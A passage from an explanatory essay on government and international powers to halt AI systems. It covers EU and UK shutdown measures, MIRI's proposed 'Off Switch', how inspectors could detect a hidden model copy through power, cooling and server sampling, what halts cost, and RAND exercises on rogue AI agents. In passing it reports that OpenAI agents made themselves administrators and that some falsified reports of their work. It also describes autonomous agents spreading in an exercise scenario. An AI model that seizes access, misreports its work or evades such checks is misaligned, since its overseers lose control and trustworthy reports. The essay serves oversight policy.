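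This procedure suits a dispute with a company better than an emergency. The Commission's AI Office may hold talks with the provider before making a request, and the Commission must give the provider a hearing before fining it. The power also concerns the European market, so a company might comply by refusing European customers while running the same model for everyone else.

It is unclear whether the power reaches a model that a company uses only internally. The act's preamble excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before release, according to gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024). OpenAI's internal model seems to fit that description. But a company can also place a model on the market by building it into its own system. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the exemption for purely internal uses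 doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk, the act's category for the most capable ones.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a much blunter power, with support from Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have allowed regulations empowering a minister to shut down an AI system or a whole data centre. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped compromise an important network and that this posed a catastrophic risk. If an operator refused, officials could have closed premises and turned off systems themselves. The operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

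The amendment covered some practical matters that the American bill leaves out. It would have required data centres to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, set up secure communications with the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before resuming work.

The House of Commons debated the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* on 16 June (Vaz, 2026). In September, members of the House of Lords were still asking for a power to switch off AI (Kelly, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026). The government refused, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would do little if the same system was available elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). A British switch could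 still stop a dangerous system that ran mainly in British data centres, though it would do little against a model sold worldwide. In October the government proposed its own powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026).

| Power | What an order can require | Does it reach an internal model? | Status |
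|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | A licence before foreigners get access | Yes, if foreign staff use it | Used in June 2026, legally disputed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Slowing, suspending or shutting down a system | Apparently not | In committee in late November |
| EU AI Act | Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model | Unsettled | In force |
| British amendment | Shutting down a system or a data centre | Apparently not | Rejected by the government |

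### An international off switch

None of these governments can order a halt everywhere. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international system that could. They use "Off Switch" to mean the technology, laws and institutions the world would need to stop AI development on demand. The stop itself, which they call a "Halt", would cover both developing and deploying the most advanced systems. They expect it might have to last for decades, until researchers could show that it was safe to continue.

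Barnett and Scher want governments to build the off switch before they agree on whether to use it. They argue that even people who doubt that AI will escape human control might want it to deal with terrorism or a military crisis. This is a good argument for preparation, but an off switch also makes it easier to order a halt by mistake or for political reasons. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that the plan would be hard to carry out and would delay AI's benefits. They also rate its risk of locking in bad values or an oppressive government as moderate.

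They propose a research programme more than a finished design. Their list of about 400 open questions includes which computers inspectors would need to monitor after a halt, and how governments could tell that known computers weren't being used to break it.

### How an outsider could check a halt

The operator's records are the most precise evidence. They should show whether each accelerator is off, idle or running a named program. Inspectors can compare them with customers' bills and look for chips that are busy without a matching job. But an intruder may be able to change the records. OpenAI's agents made themselves administrators in July, and some falsified reports of their own work. Attestation gives inspectors signed evidence about a chip's software, though it doesn't identify the model.

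Electricity use is harder to fake, but a small share of a large site's power can run many copies. If a 100 MW site stopped 99% of its work, the remaining 1 MW could still power about 70 to 100 eight-accelerator servers, which draw about 10 to 14 kW each. Each server could hold two copies of the compressed Mistral Large 4.

A good electricity meter is accurate to within about 0.2%, or 200 kW at this site, so it could register 1 MW. Identifying the cause is harder, because the power used for cooling and other customers' work can easily change by more than 1 MW.

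The check is much easier if the servers are switched off rather than left idle. Suppose the site has 7,000 servers and each draws 2.5 kW when idle, or 17.5 MW in total. If 70 of them start running a model at 14 kW each, the total rises by about 0.8 MW, which is less than 5%. If all the servers are off and the lights and security systems draw 0.5 MW, starting the same 70 servers roughly triples the reading. Meters on individual racks make the check easier still, because one busy server is obvious in a rack that should be drawing nothing. Inspectors also have to measure any on-site generators, because the utility's meter won't include their output.

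Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Removing 1 MW of heat takes about 24 litres of water a second if the water warms by 10°C. Inspectors could detect that heat with sensors in the cooling pipes of a hall that was supposed to be off. A thermal camera outside might show that a whole site was running, but 1 MW would be easy to miss at a site built for 100 MW.

Network traffic reveals little about a model that is already running. A server that handles 100 conversations at 50 tokens a second each sends only about 20 kilobytes of text a second, far less than one video stream. Encryption hides the content of the text.

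Inspectors therefore need to go inside and look at what the servers are running, though checking a random sample can be enough. If 70 of the 7,000 servers are secretly running the model, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only seven are, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would have to check about 2,400 servers to get back to 95%.

These odds hold only if the operator can't predict the sample or move the model during the visit, so inspectors should restrict the site's internal network first. They also have to recognise the model, even if someone has compressed or retrained it. One way is to give a suspected copy test questions and compare its answers with the original's.

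The same methods can reveal a restart. A server's power use jumps when it begins work, the orchestrator's count of instances rises above zero, and the server has to read the model's weight files. Nobody should need those files during a halt, so the storage system can alert investigators to any attempt to open them or obtain their decryption key. If the server loads the weights over a network, there is also a sudden transfer of hundreds of gigabytes.

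Continuous monitoring matters because an inspector who visits once a week could miss a copy that ran for the six days in between. Inspectors could also use methods from nuclear safeguards, such as putting numbered seals on equipment and leaving cameras running between visits. If a seal on a circuit breaker were broken, inspectors would know where to look, though the broken seal wouldn't prove that someone had restarted the model.

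These checks apply only to sites that inspectors know about. They can show that a particular company has obeyed an order, but they can't rule out a copy running elsewhere.

### What a halt costs

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries and found that output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools for getting round internet blocks also rose, so part of the recovery may have come from people evading the ban.

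Ordinary outages have measurable effects too. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that share trading fell while ChatGPT was down, especially in companies that had just been in the news. Both studies date from a time when people mostly used AI as an adviser, so they offer little evidence of what would happen if agents that handle a company's daily work all stopped at once.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 affected far more people. Anthropic objected that the government was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers could switch to an older one. An order to stop all of Anthropic's models, or every advanced model, would have left them with far fewer alternatives.

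A fallback also needs enough hardware. Suppose three companies each serve a third of all customers and their servers are 70% busy. If one company stops and its customers split evenly between the other two, each would need 105% of its capacity. The stopped company's servers could help by running a different model, unless the order also covered the hardware.

Shutting down a whole data centre affects customers who don't use AI. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* points out that trading and settlement systems may share the building with the dangerous model. Stopping only the model is more proportionate, but the operator needs an up-to-date record of where it runs and which services depend on it. Hospitals and power companies would need the same information, and their staff would need to have practised a way to work without the model.

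A halt can also deprive people of tools for dealing with the emergency. Hugging Face used an AI model to sort through the evidence of July's attack, and an order that stopped all models would have slowed that work.

The American bill would require companies to preserve weights and monitoring data but doesn't mention evidence in the accelerators' memory, which a fast stop destroys. Copying all 1.43 TB of memory from an eight-B200 server to storage that writes 5 GB a second would take almost five minutes, so engineers could copy the memory of a few isolated servers and stop the rest immediately.

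False alarms add to the disruption halts cause, and people may disagree about what counts as one. Anthropic argues that the method behind the June order exposed no unusual danger. All the other models it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but anyone with access to those models could repeat the test. The new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests, so the disruption to customers continued after the model returned.

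Longer stops should require more evidence because they deprive customers of more service. If an automatic system mistakenly paused a model for an hour every month, customers would lose 12 hours of service a year, less than in the AWS outage of October 2025. The 18 days without Fable 5 came to 432 hours, as much as 36 years of those monthly mistakes.

Developers and governments also need to agree on how serious a problem is. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. It would measure how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. Such a scale could have given both sides more definite criteria to debate in June.

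### Deciding when the cause is unclear

In an emergency, officials may have to act before they know that an AI is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in 2025 in which RAND tested this. Fifty people, 17 of them current or former US officials, played the president's senior security advisers in a scenario called "Robot Insurgency".

Each exercise lasted two hours. It began with a cyberattack by an unknown attacker that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The attack had targeted vehicles, robots, drones, and water and power systems. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

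The players' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If the cause was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly, which they could hardly seek while preparing for that conflict. A week's uncertainty is realistic, since Hugging Face took that long in July to learn whose agents it had removed.

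The players did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, which they called "no-regret" options. These included isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, strengthening the defences of essential services and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

Players were much less confident about a wider shutdown. In all four exercises, they questioned whether the United States could carry one out. They didn't know which systems to unplug first or what the side effects would be, and they wanted a plan that the government had not yet written. Many of the machines would belong to private companies or come from foreign manufacturers, so officials would need those companies' help.

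The exercises show how some experienced people reason under pressure, but they don't test whether a shutdown would work. RAND chose the players and the scenario, and the players discussed what to do but didn't switch anything off.

It is unknown whether any company or government has privately rehearsed a full halt. The rejected British amendment would have required drills, but the American bill would not. Developers could first rehearse with models they are about to retire, since they have already warned customers to move. A developer could order every cloud provider to stop the old model at a set time, record when each one finished and ask outside inspectors to look for copies still running. It could also hide a few test copies beforehand to see whether the inspectors find them.
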